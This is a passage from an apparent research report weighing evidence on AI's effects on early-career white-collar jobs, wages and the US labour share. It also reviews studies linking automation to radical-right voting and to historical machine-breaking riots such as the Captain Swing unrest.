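The decline also started too early for ChatGPT to have set it off. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between the start of the pandemic and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, and by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, exposed jobs were back at their relative position of 2018–2019. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction should have stopped there, but the decline went on for another 17 points. However, those 17 points took more than three and a half years, while the first 13 took less than two and a half, so on average the decline was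 no faster after ChatGPT than before it.

Other American studies have mixed results. Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trend may be older, according to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, found that exposed sectors had gained jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "early, descriptive indicators" and not estimates of what AI caused.

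### Why household surveys look calmer

ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so they are not representative of the country. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's payrolls with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 13 points in the payrolls and 2 points in the survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero.

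The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed occupations grew more slowly than in unexposed ones in ADP's records, but much faster in the survey. Some of that difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau counts immigrants, but young people may also have found office jobs in hospitals, schools and public agencies that ADP's sample covers poorly. If so, 19% is reasonable for private offices but far too high for the country as a whole.

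The Current Population Survey, which produces the official unemployment rate, gives similar results. Researchers at Anthropic used it to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who have no exposure, and found that the gap between their unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They could have detected a rise in the gap of about one percentage point, so a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" would have been obvious. Among people aged 22 to 25, the share who start a job in an exposed occupation each month has averaged 14% less than in 2022. That estimate is only just statistically significant, and they found no such drop among older workers.

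Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high in the summer of 2026, when several prominent people had expected AI to hurt graduates' job prospects. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. The group's unemployment had also not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

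Fairlie and Wu also tried a broader measure, which adds graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one. The rate was nearly two points higher on this measure, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. Across occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was linked to remote work.

Even so, the survey and payroll findings are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. In ADP's records, the loss of AI-exposed jobs alone would have cut total employment among 22–25-year-olds by about 6%, but it fell by about 2% because less exposed occupations took on more young people. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a shop counts as employed in all of these surveys, and one who went back for a master's degree is not counted in Fairlie and Wu's group. Similarly, when telephone exchanges were automated, young women still found work, but more of them found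 it in restaurants than in offices.

### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations cannot show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that have stopped hiring. ADP removes firms' names from the data it gives researchers, so they cannot match its payrolls to records of which firms use AI. Researchers can match such records in Denmark, which has the highest rate of AI use by businesses in the European Union.

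In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, matched an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in Denmark. They studied firms that first reported using AI in 2023, because later adopters have had less time to react. Also, by 2025, when 43% of firms used AI, those still without it made an odd comparison group. The economists estimated each firm's growth trend from 2021 and 2022 and extended it forward. They then measured how far adopters had fallen below their own trends, compared with non-adopters in the same industry.

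After two years the adopters were 6% further below their trend lines than the non-adopters, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%. A firm can fall below its line while still adding staff. If it grew 5% a year before 2023 and 2% a year afterwards, it would be about 8% below its line after three years.

The whole gap comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment fell about 15% below its expected level. Total employment at larger adopters stayed near its expected level, though they moved staff from exposed occupations into others. As in the United States, firms hired less but did not lay off more people, and young graduates were affected most. Adopters' employment was 25% below its expected level in exposed occupations and 7% below in others.

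The result depends heavily on those trend lines. They project growth over three years from two unusual ones, when firms were recovering from the pandemic, so an error of one percentage point a year in a firm's growth becomes about 3% after three years. Firms that expanded fast and tried new tools early may have been due to slow down anyway. In an earlier version, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026, *Prompting Change*) put the two-year shortfall at 8%, and at about 14% when they weighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters. All the estimates show a shortfall, but its size is uncertain, and the economists do not claim that AI caused it.

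Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied the same country in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* and found no such effect. The paper is the full version of the study of 25,000 workers that found no effect on earnings. Young people's employment also fell in exposed occupations, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not, even where employers also provided the tools and training. Hiring, departures and total wages did not differ between the two groups either.

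Some of the conflict comes from timing. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in December 2024, before most agents that do whole tasks arrived, and the central bank's gap kept growing for another year. Their comparison group also included AI users, since about 40% of workers at workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots had tried one at work. They also surveyed workers in eleven occupations, while the central bank asked firms. None of this fully explains why the central bank found a sizeable gap by early 2025 when Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out even a modest one a few months earlier.

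Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes in the work itself. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output or fitting it into the firm's routines, compared with 8% where the employer did nothing. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', as Autor and Thompson would expect if AI lets people into jobs that used to need more expertise. They are too few to affect the average, and people about to change jobs may simply have been keener to try new tools.

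Evidence from the rest of Europe is more encouraging. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 companies in the EU and the United States. Well-run firms are more likely to buy AI and to grow, so they assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms instead of using its own decision. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment at the firms that used it. A European Central Bank analysis, reported by the Cyprus Mail (2026), compared firms of similar size, age and profitability and also found that AI was not yet replacing jobs.

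Studies of adopting firms can miss job losses at their competitors. A translation agency that adopts AI may cut its prices, win customers from a rival without AI and keep all its staff, while the rival closes. Comparing the two would make AI look good for employment. The Danish central bank's results, by contrast, would overstate job losses if applied to the whole economy, because the shrinking adopters employ too few people to change the national total. Adoption also explains only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries. Bonin and colleagues suggest that the people adopters did not hire found work elsewhere. Consistent with this, young Danes' employment has followed much the same path as older people's.

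### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, which adds up the cuts that companies publicly attribute to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported a total of 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

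Monthly counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI vary too much to show a trend, partly because a few large announcements can account for most of a month's total. Companies blamed AI for about 21,900 layoffs in April 2026, then the highest figure on record, according to Fortune (2026). In October the number was about 1,200, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

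Companies also have reasons to misreport AI's role in job cuts. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 looks better if it says AI has made them unnecessary, while a firm that has replaced its call centre with AI may prefer not to say so. Above all, the count misses jobs that companies leave unfilled, and both American and Danish payroll records suggest that most of the adjustment has happened this way.

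Goldman compares the 208,000 with 319,000 extra construction jobs from building data centres. The comparison is fair for the national total, but a graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and the construction work will not last. Fortune cites an American Edge Project estimate of about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs from the data-centre boom and only around 697,000 permanent jobs running the buildings.

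Goldman's analysts have become more worried during 2026. In August they found AI's effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Wilkins writes that by late October a Goldman memo described them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported the bank's finding that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over do worst. AI may therefore be harming both people in their early twenties, who struggle to get a first job, and a smaller number of older people, who lose good jobs and take longer to replace them.

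### Pay

Pay has moved much less than hiring.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Annual base salary at US firms, to June 2026 | Little difference by exposure or age |
| Bonin and colleagues | Average hourly wage at Danish firms, to late 2025 | No difference between adopters and others |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Monthly earnings of Danish workers, to December 2024 | No effect larger than 2% |

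None of these measures is ideal. Base salary leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which make up a large part of pay in the jobs that AI affects most. Average salary can also change because the mix of staff changes. Suppose a firm has eight experienced analysts on $90,000 and two juniors on $50,000. If both juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, its average salary rises from $82,000 to $90,000 without anyone getting a raise.

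Bonin and colleagues point out another limitation of the Danish comparison between firms. If AI lowers what copywriters can earn everywhere, firms with and without AI will both pay them less, and the difference between the two will still be zero.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people use Claude for them. Wages grew more slowly in the occupations where people use AI more, and employment did not fall. These results conflict less with the payroll study than they seem to, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slightly slower growth in inflation-adjusted base pay in exposed occupations, at all ages, when they looked only at people who had stayed with the same employer. The Apollo comparison also covers the years after the pandemic, when wages rose unusually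 fast for waiters, cleaners and warehouse workers, so accountants' wages would have grown more slowly than theirs even without AI.

Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, so it makes sense that hiring would fall before pay. The opposite happened to the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed while their numbers were still at their peak. Salaries may fall later, as contracts come up for renewal and more applicants compete for each post.

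### The labour share

In September 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) announced that workers had received 52.8% of the output of American businesses in the second quarter, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Many people took this as evidence that AI was already moving income from workers to owners. A few weeks later, the government updated the national accounts. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in November, revised the second-quarter share to about 53.4% and reported 53.0% for the third quarter, the new record low. The same revision changed real hourly pay over the year to the second quarter from a 0.1% fall to a 1.1% rise.

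Most of the decline in the labour share predates ChatGPT. The share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s, according to Scheid (2026), and was still 63.9% at the beginning of 2000, according to Popular Information. The Bureau's indexes imply that it was about 56.5% in 2017 and 54.6% in 2023, when few firms had done more than try out a chatbot. More than four-fifths of the fall since the 1980s had therefore happened by 2023. Weaker unions, imports, earlier automation and changes in measurement could each explain some of that part.

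The fall since 2023 is only 1.6 percentage points, but more than half of it came in the latest year. The causes of that drop are visible in the figures, because the labour share changes in a simple way:

change in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour − growth in the prices firms charge

| Year to the third quarter | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Prices firms charge | Labour share |
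| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | +4.8% | +3.1% | +1.8% | −0.1% |
| 2025 | +4.2% | +2.7% | +2.7% | −1.2% |
| 2026 | +4.5% | +2.1% | +4.1% | −1.6% |

(The last column gives the change as a percentage of the share, and the rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing faster. Instead, its growth has slowed from 3.1% to 2.1% a year. Hourly pay grew about as fast as before, but firms' prices rose more than twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024, and pay did not keep up. The record low in the labour share therefore looks more like the result of a burst of inflation than of displacement. Pay often catches up after such a burst, so the share may recover a little. AI could still be contributing, since demand for chips and electricity pushes up prices, but that is different from AI replacing workers.

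The rest of output includes shareholders' profits, interest, taxes such as import duties, and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Building many data centres adds to the equipment a country must eventually replace.

### Real pay, profits and wealth

The Bureau's figures imply that average hourly pay, including benefits and after inflation, was about 5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Output per hour rose by nearly 11% in the same period, more than twice as much. Large raises at the top can pull up the pay average, so it is a poor guide to a typical office worker's pay, and it doesn't cover people who didn't get a job.

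Corporate profits made up 12.1% of national income in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share since 1950, and pay made up 51%. Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal calculated these shares from official data, as reported by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet. His figure for pay is lower than the Bureau's because it covers the whole economy and treats self-employed income differently.

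Because the top tenth of households own most of the country's wealth, wealth inequality has probably grown with profits since 2022. AI's contribution to that growth is much harder to estimate, because the Survey of Consumer Finances, the source for Barr's November figures, runs only every three years, and share prices have risen partly on hopes of AI profits that may not arrive.

The fall in labour's share of income is also largely American, since Autor and Kausik found no fall in eleven other rich countries up to 2021. The European evidence since then covers individual firms, and neither the Danish nor the EU-wide studies found that AI had changed wages or productivity enough to affect national totals.

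### Displacement or a weak hiring cycle

So far, the records fit both early AI displacement and an ordinary hiring slump, in which employers keep the staff they have and wait to hire more. Either would produce fewer openings for beginners, few layoffs and steady salaries. The unemployment rate of recent graduates is a poor test of which is happening, because any hiring slump hurts young people, nearly all of whom need someone to hire them.

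A better test is the gap between young people in exposed occupations and young people in other occupations. If hiring picks up and junior programmers recover along with junior nurses, the business cycle was the cause. So far the gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, while interest rates were falling. This is evidence against the business cycle as the cause, but not necessarily evidence for AI, because remote work and weaker schooling during the pandemic would also have lasting effects.

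Comparing firms helps separate AI's effect from those other lasting causes. If AI is responsible, hiring should fall most at the firms that use it most. The two Danish studies disagree about whether this happens. American researchers could repeat the test on a much larger scale if payroll companies let them link payroll records to firms' spending on AI. They would still have to account for firms that buy AI because business is already bad.

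Productivity should also differ between a slump, when sales and hiring fall together, and displacement, when output keeps growing while hiring stays weak. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in February 2026 that unemployment could rise during a productivity boom without any shortage of demand. Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) reported her conclusion that cutting interest rates might then add to inflation without bringing the jobs back. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, so no such boom is visible yet, though it may be too early to expect one. If the missing young workers are about 1% of employment, replacing all of them with software would add only about 1% to output per hour, spread over more than three years.

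The next recession and the recovery after it may give the clearest evidence of whether AI is displacing white-collar workers. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). On that evidence, low layoffs during an expansion are weak reassurance, because firms may already have the software and be waiting for a reason to cut. Layoffs among clerks and analysts would rise in a recession whether the cause was AI or a weak hiring cycle. But if, a year or two into the recovery, companies were producing as much as before and those jobs had still not come back, a weak hiring cycle could no longer explain the losses.

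## Studies of how automation changes votes

Since 2022, AI has affected jobs mostly through posts that employers never filled. These less visible losses could still affect elections, because studies of robots and computers suggest that automation changes votes even among workers who keep their jobs. Most of these studies are about the radical right, meaning parties that combine hostility to immigration with attacks on the political establishment, such as the National Rally in France and Alternative for Germany.

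### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each region's exposure to robots with the method Acemoglu and Restrepo used for American commuting zones, including its use of robot purchases in other countries. They compared only regions voting in the same national election, so a nationwide scandal or recession could not explain the result.

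Radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote where exposure was one standard deviation higher, an increase of about a third on their average share of 5.7%. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 3.4 points.

Some people in a region gain from robots and others lose, so Anelli and colleagues also measured each voter's exposure. A voter's current job is a poor guide, because a car worker who lost that job and now cleans a restaurant would look safe from robots. They therefore used employment records from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs a person of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have had. They scored how easily machines could do those jobs and multiplied the result by the national growth in robots. Among about 100,000 voters, one standard deviation more exposure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by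 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how they scored the jobs. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found a similar pattern in 13 countries. Bocconi University, where all three work, puts the gap in radical-right support between voters at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure at 3.5 percentage points.

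The individual estimates are less convincing than the regional ones. Everyone in a country faces the same national growth in robots, so at any one election voters' exposure scores differ only by age, sex, education and region, and less educated men may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. In the 2019 paper, one standard deviation more exposure also goes with a 13-point lower chance of having a permanent contract. Robots can hardly have caused all of that difference, since the average region added fewer than one robot per 10,000 workers a year. The regional comparison is safer because it can adjust for each voter's age, sex and education, and it still gives an effect of 1.4 points. But regions with many car plants may differ from others in ways unrelated to robots.

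The individual estimates also show which parties lost votes. Anelli and colleagues sorted parties by their views on economic policy and on openness to trade and international cooperation. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to automation.

| Type of party | Change in the chance of voting for it |
| --- | --- |
| Protectionist right, including most radical-right parties | +2.3 points |
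| Protectionist left | +0.4 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Pro-trade left, mostly mainstream | −1.4 points |
| Pro-trade right | −1.4 points |

### The 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked in *Political machinery* whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency. Across 3,108 American counties, they compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 with the growth in robots in local industries from 2011 to 2015. Trump's gain over Mitt Romney's 2012 share was 1.3 percentage points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robot growth than in one at the 25th. The difference shrank to about 0.4 points when they adjusted for education, race, manufacturing and Chinese imports, and compared only counties in the same state.

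Frey and colleagues then replaced each area's 2011 industries with its 1980 ones, because recent local troubles could not have affected the 1980 industries. The difference rose to about 0.9 points. From this estimate, they calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won the election if exposure to robots had grown 95% less. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the smaller estimate of 0.4 points.

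| State | Trump's actual lead | Lead with 95% less robot growth, larger estimate | Lead with 95% less robot growth, smaller estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.22 points | −3.75 | −1.43 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 points | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 points | −0.26 | 0.34 |

With the smaller estimate, Trump would have lost Michigan but still won the presidency with 290 of the 538 electoral votes. With the larger one, he would also have lost Pennsylvania, but by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

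Using the industries of 1980 also does not rule out that American manufacturers bought robots because they were already struggling. When Frey and colleagues followed Acemoglu and Restrepo in using European robot purchases, the estimate from their strictest comparison became five times larger, but its margin of error was so wide that it included zero. Robots probably added to Trump's vote in the places with the most robots, but the evidence that they decided the election is weak.

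Economists have made the same claim about trade. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found in *Importing Political Polarization?* that American areas facing more competition from Chinese imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. In a companion note, they calculated that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. The automation and trade calculations could both be right, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, and almost anything that moved a fraction of a per cent of voters could have decided the result.

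Autor and colleagues also found that economic losses from the same shock made voters more partisan, though which party gained depended on a county's ethnic makeup. Counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress, while those where ethnic minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

### Lost income and lost status

Automation could change votes by lowering people's income. Workers who earn less, or expect to, have more reason to want benefits and redistribution, and surveys find that people in jobs at risk of automation do want more of both. Yet Anelli and colleagues found that left-wing parties did not gain. They suggest that governments short of money after the 2008 financial crisis could not credibly promise compensation, and that the mainstream left and right had come to offer similar economic policies. Unions,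 which used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, had also weakened. Piero Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that he suspected this partly explained why the reaction was right-wing.

Status decline fits the turn to the right better. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall used surveys from many rich countries that asked people to place themselves on a social ladder. Between the late 1980s and 2014, men with little education began placing themselves lower relative to other people, and people who placed themselves lower were more likely to support the populist right. Gidron and Hall argue that these men lost status because well-paid factory jobs disappeared and because hard work came to bring less respect and knowledge more. Radical-right parties promise to restore the old order, which appeals to people who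 had a better place in it.

Gidron and Hall did not show that economic change caused the decline in status. Jacobs and Kayser (2025), in *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, tried to fill that gap by measuring status by people's jobs instead of their feelings. They used surveys from 11 western European countries between 2002 and 2020, and compared each person's occupation with the one their higher-ranked parent held when the person was 14. People one step below their parents on a four-step scale were nearly 3 percentage points more likely to vote for the far right than people on the same step.

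People with lower-status jobs than their parents might vote for the far right because of their current status, not because they fell. To separate the two effects, Jacobs and Kayser used people who had stayed at their parents' status level as a baseline. They treated a person who had moved as a mixture of the level they came from and the level they reached, and attributed any remaining difference to the move. Falling still raised the far-right vote, while rising made little difference. Ciccolini, in *Who Is Left Behind?*, reached a similar result with income. Across 23 western European elections, radical-right parties did better among social classes whose position relative to others had worsened.

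### Workers who stay and workers who leave

*The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) followed people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over several years to test whether fear of loss or actual loss matters more. All started in routine jobs, which make up 25% to 30% of employment in rich countries and include many office jobs. According to the summary in *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024), workers who kept routine jobs moved towards right-wing populists. Those who lost or left them moved towards the left or stopped voting. They were 6% to 15% more likely to abstain.

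Routine jobs decline mostly because firms do not replace people who retire, so many more workers keep these jobs than lose them. In a British study that Jacobs and colleagues cite, 64.5% of routine workers were still in routine work when the study ended, and 3.4% became unemployed. If every unemployed worker switched parties, about 3 in 100 routine workers' votes would change. The same number would change if about one in 20 of the workers who stayed switched.

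Other studies seem to contradict Kurer. According to Jacobs and Kayser, one of the most consistent findings in this research is that unemployed people are especially likely to vote for right-wing populists. But studies of party choice usually count only people who voted. If losing a job makes many people abstain, the unemployed people who still vote may be unusually angry. Kurer's study would also leave out the many unemployed people who never had a routine job.

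Zhen Jie Im and his co-authors, who wrote about the "losers of automation", found that workers in eleven countries were more likely to vote for the radical right if their occupations were at higher risk of automation, as Anelli and colleagues report. The effect also appeared among workers who had not yet lost much and said they were coping on their present income.

### Why benefits did not prevent the shift

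Benefits replace lost income, but many voters in these studies still had their wages. An unemployment benefit worth 80% of a clerk's salary pays nothing to a colleague who still has a job but expects to lose it next. Kurer concludes that traditional welfare policy might be an ineffective remedy for right-wing populism.

The political scientist Jane Gingrich is less pessimistic. In the 2019 work that Jacobs and colleagues quote, she argued that social programmes had probably prevented much radicalisation and that cutting them could provoke a backlash. But she thought compensation did less to offset the effects of automation than those of globalisation, because workers risk "losing both income and status". Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas found that rising unemployment did not increase far-right support in European countries with generous benefits and strong job protection. This is compatible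 with Kurer's result, because they studied the effect of people losing work and his result is mostly about people who keep it.

The proposals for AI mostly replace income too. Wage insurance would help a laid-off paralegal who now drives a delivery van, and might keep them voting. It would do less for the paralegal's former colleagues. White-collar workers, like factory workers, can lose more than income, since *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) finds that white- and blue-collar workers value their jobs for non-monetary reasons about equally often.

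### Culture and immigration

Many political scientists think attitudes to immigration and national identity explain far more of the radical-right vote than economics does. Radical-right parties campaign mainly on immigration, and their voters differ from other voters mainly in their views on it. Diana Mutz interviewed the same Americans before the 2012 and 2016 elections. Growing worry about their group's status predicted a move towards Trump, while a worsening of their own finances did not. Jacobs and Kayser object that four years is too short to capture a decline that may last a working life, and that studying one candidate in one country is too narrow a test.

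The competing explanations are hard to separate because economic losses can change people's views on culture. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose whom a company should lay off. They chose more immigrants when the company was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was restructuring. If automation makes people more hostile to immigrants, a study that adjusts for that hostility will hide part of automation's effect. When Anelli and colleagues adjusted for voters' occupational class, basic values and views on gay rights in their 2019 paper, the effect fell by about a quarter. In their 2021 paper, the effect remained after they adjusted for hostility to immigrants, status threat and traditional values.

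Jacobs and Kayser's results suggest that economic and cultural grievances are partly different. Falling below one's parents' social position was linked to distrust of the political system and to fears that immigration harms the economy. It was only weakly linked to disliking immigrants for other reasons. That dislike was more common among people who had always had low-status jobs.

Both accounts can be true of different voters. According to *Income change and sympathy for right-wing populist parties in the Netherlands*, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas argue that a core of supporters votes for the populist right because of immigration and culture, while a larger outer group does so because of economic worries. Each person in the outer group is less likely to vote for these parties, but the group is large enough to supply more votes than the core. Automation could therefore substantially affect the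 size of a radical-right party without explaining why the party exists.

### The people who gained

Studies of workers harmed by automation leave out most of the workforce. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed 61,071 British workers between 1997 and 2017. They measured each industry's computer equipment and software per employee, and compared each worker with the same worker in the same industry in years when that amount was higher or lower.

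When an industry added £1,000 of this equipment per worker, graduates' take-home pay rose by about £770 a year and the pay of people with no qualifications fell by about £310. Support for the Conservatives among the highly educated and turnout among graduates each rose by about 0.6 points. People who benefited became more likely to support whichever party was in government. Gallego and colleagues found some evidence that unskilled workers moved towards the UK Independence Party, a right-wing populist party.

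Gallego and colleagues estimate that about 61% of the workers in their sample gained from digitalisation, about a fifth were unaffected and about a fifth lost. The study probably understates the losers because it leaves out people who were not in an industry, including many of the unemployed. Still, the ordinary winners, whom the researchers call a "stabilizing force" in politics, greatly outnumber the losers.

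These winners are largely the people whose work AI can now do. If AI lowers their pay, the largest group of voters with an economic reason to support the status quo would shrink. The political effect could be larger than that of their earlier gains, because Jacobs and Kayser found that rising has little political effect compared with falling. But Gallego and colleagues studied small, steady improvements, so their figures cannot show how people would react to losing a career.

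### What displaced professionals might do

Among white-collar workers, the evidence applies best to clerks. Kurer counts them as routine workers, and Anelli and colleagues found that they were already about 1 percentage point more likely to vote for the radical right than professionals and large employers, the comparison group. Managers were no more likely to do so than that group, and teachers, social workers and others in similar jobs were nearly 2 points less likely.

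Professionals' existing party loyalties also differ between countries. The British graduates who gained from computers moved towards the Conservatives. In the United States, Trump won white voters without degrees by the widest margin of any candidate since 1980, and many graduates have moved towards the Democrats. In western Europe, many teachers and social workers vote for the left because of its liberal values. A laid-off lawyer might punish the government, move to a left-wing party that promises to tax AI companies, or turn to a party that wants to restrict AI. The robot studies don't show which is most likely, because few of the people in them had degrees. Women are also less likely than men to vote for the radical right, by about 1.7 points in western Europe, and they make up a larger share of the American workers most exposed to AI than of other American workers.

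Ciccolini's result points the other way. It concerns relative position, which AI could lower for professionals without making them poor. In the earlier example of the accountant and the electrician, pay inequality shrinks, but the accountant loses most of a long-standing advantage, the kind of loss associated with radical-right voting. A narrower pay gap may therefore increase political discontent, at least for a time.

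Young people may be the group to watch. A lawyer's child who cannot get a junior post and manages a shop instead has probably fallen at least one step on Jacobs and Kayser's scale. They studied only people over 30, because a low-status job at 23 often turns out to be temporary. Most of the young people who have missed out on junior posts since 2022 will not turn 30 until around 2030, so a political reaction could lag well behind the payroll data. They also studied only western Europe. Radical-right parties in eastern Europe are more left-wing on economics and attract voters for different reasons, according to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*.

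Turnout could matter as much as party choice. If displaced professionals react as Kurer's displaced routine workers did, many will stop voting. Fewer protest votes would make politics look calmer, but the people AI had hurt most would have less influence over the government's response.

### A change of government is not instability

A radical-right party that rises from 5.7% to 7.5% of the vote gains a few seats under proportional representation, and perhaps a place in a coalition. In a two-party system, a much smaller shift can decide who becomes president. In both cases, voters who are unhappy with their prospects express it through elections, as they are meant to in a democracy. Frey and colleagues point out that most British workers who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution could not vote.

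Nearly all of this evidence concerns anti-establishment voting rather than the breakdown of democracy. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics, which could matter later. But these studies do not follow what happens after the election, such as whether the winners weaken the courts or lose the next vote. The electoral gains may not last either. In a 2017 version of the study, Kurer reported that support for right-wing populists faded once people left routine jobs, whether they moved to better work or worse. Where a threatened occupation shrinks slowly, its workers may spend decades afraid of losing their jobs. If AI replaced them within a few years, that period of fear would be shorter, but many more people would be out of work at the same time.

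## Studies of riots, revolts and democratic breakdown

People expressed most of the discontent in the studies of robots and computers through voting. Riots, coups and attacks on democratic institutions are much rarer in rich countries, so researchers studying their causes have to look back centuries or compare many countries. Most of these researchers study shocks other than automation.

### Machine-breakers

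The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, knitters broke stocking frames of a type more than 200 years old because they objected to employers using them to make shoddy goods with untrained labour. The croppers of Yorkshire, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, had a grievance closer to that of a displaced professional, because the machines they attacked did their job. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York in January 1813. Food was also expensive in those years and war had closed export markets, so it is hard to tell how much of the violence machines caused.

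*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies a better test case, the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–1832, which were the largest wave of unrest in English history. Farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a flail. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and arson, looting and machine-breaking spread through 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually put down the riots.

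Caprettini and Voth located the machines using official farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided machines where labourers were already angry, or some other hardship may have gone with both machines and riots. The two economists therefore used the soil. Early machines paid only for wheat, and Britain's heavy clay made wheat hard to grow, so farmers on clay bought fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. A parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.037 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.206 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then

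riots per machine = 0.206 / 0.037 ≈ 5.6

Adjusting for population, distance from the first riot and other differences raises the figure to about 6.5.

The evidence that the machines increased unrest is stronger than the estimate of 6.5 riots per machine. Before 1830, soil type did not predict unrest, and it had no clear link to spending on poor relief or to the share of people who worked on farms. But at 6.5 riots each, the roughly 600 machines in the records would have caused about 3,900 riots, more than took place. The true effect may be near the bottom of the margin of error, which runs from about 3 to 10 riots per machine, or wheat farming may also have caused unrest in other ways. The records also miss many machines, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a machine had an advertisement for one.

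Machines provoked less rioting where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more remote half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, on which poor families kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they rely on simple correlations, as the soil method does not work well on half the sample.

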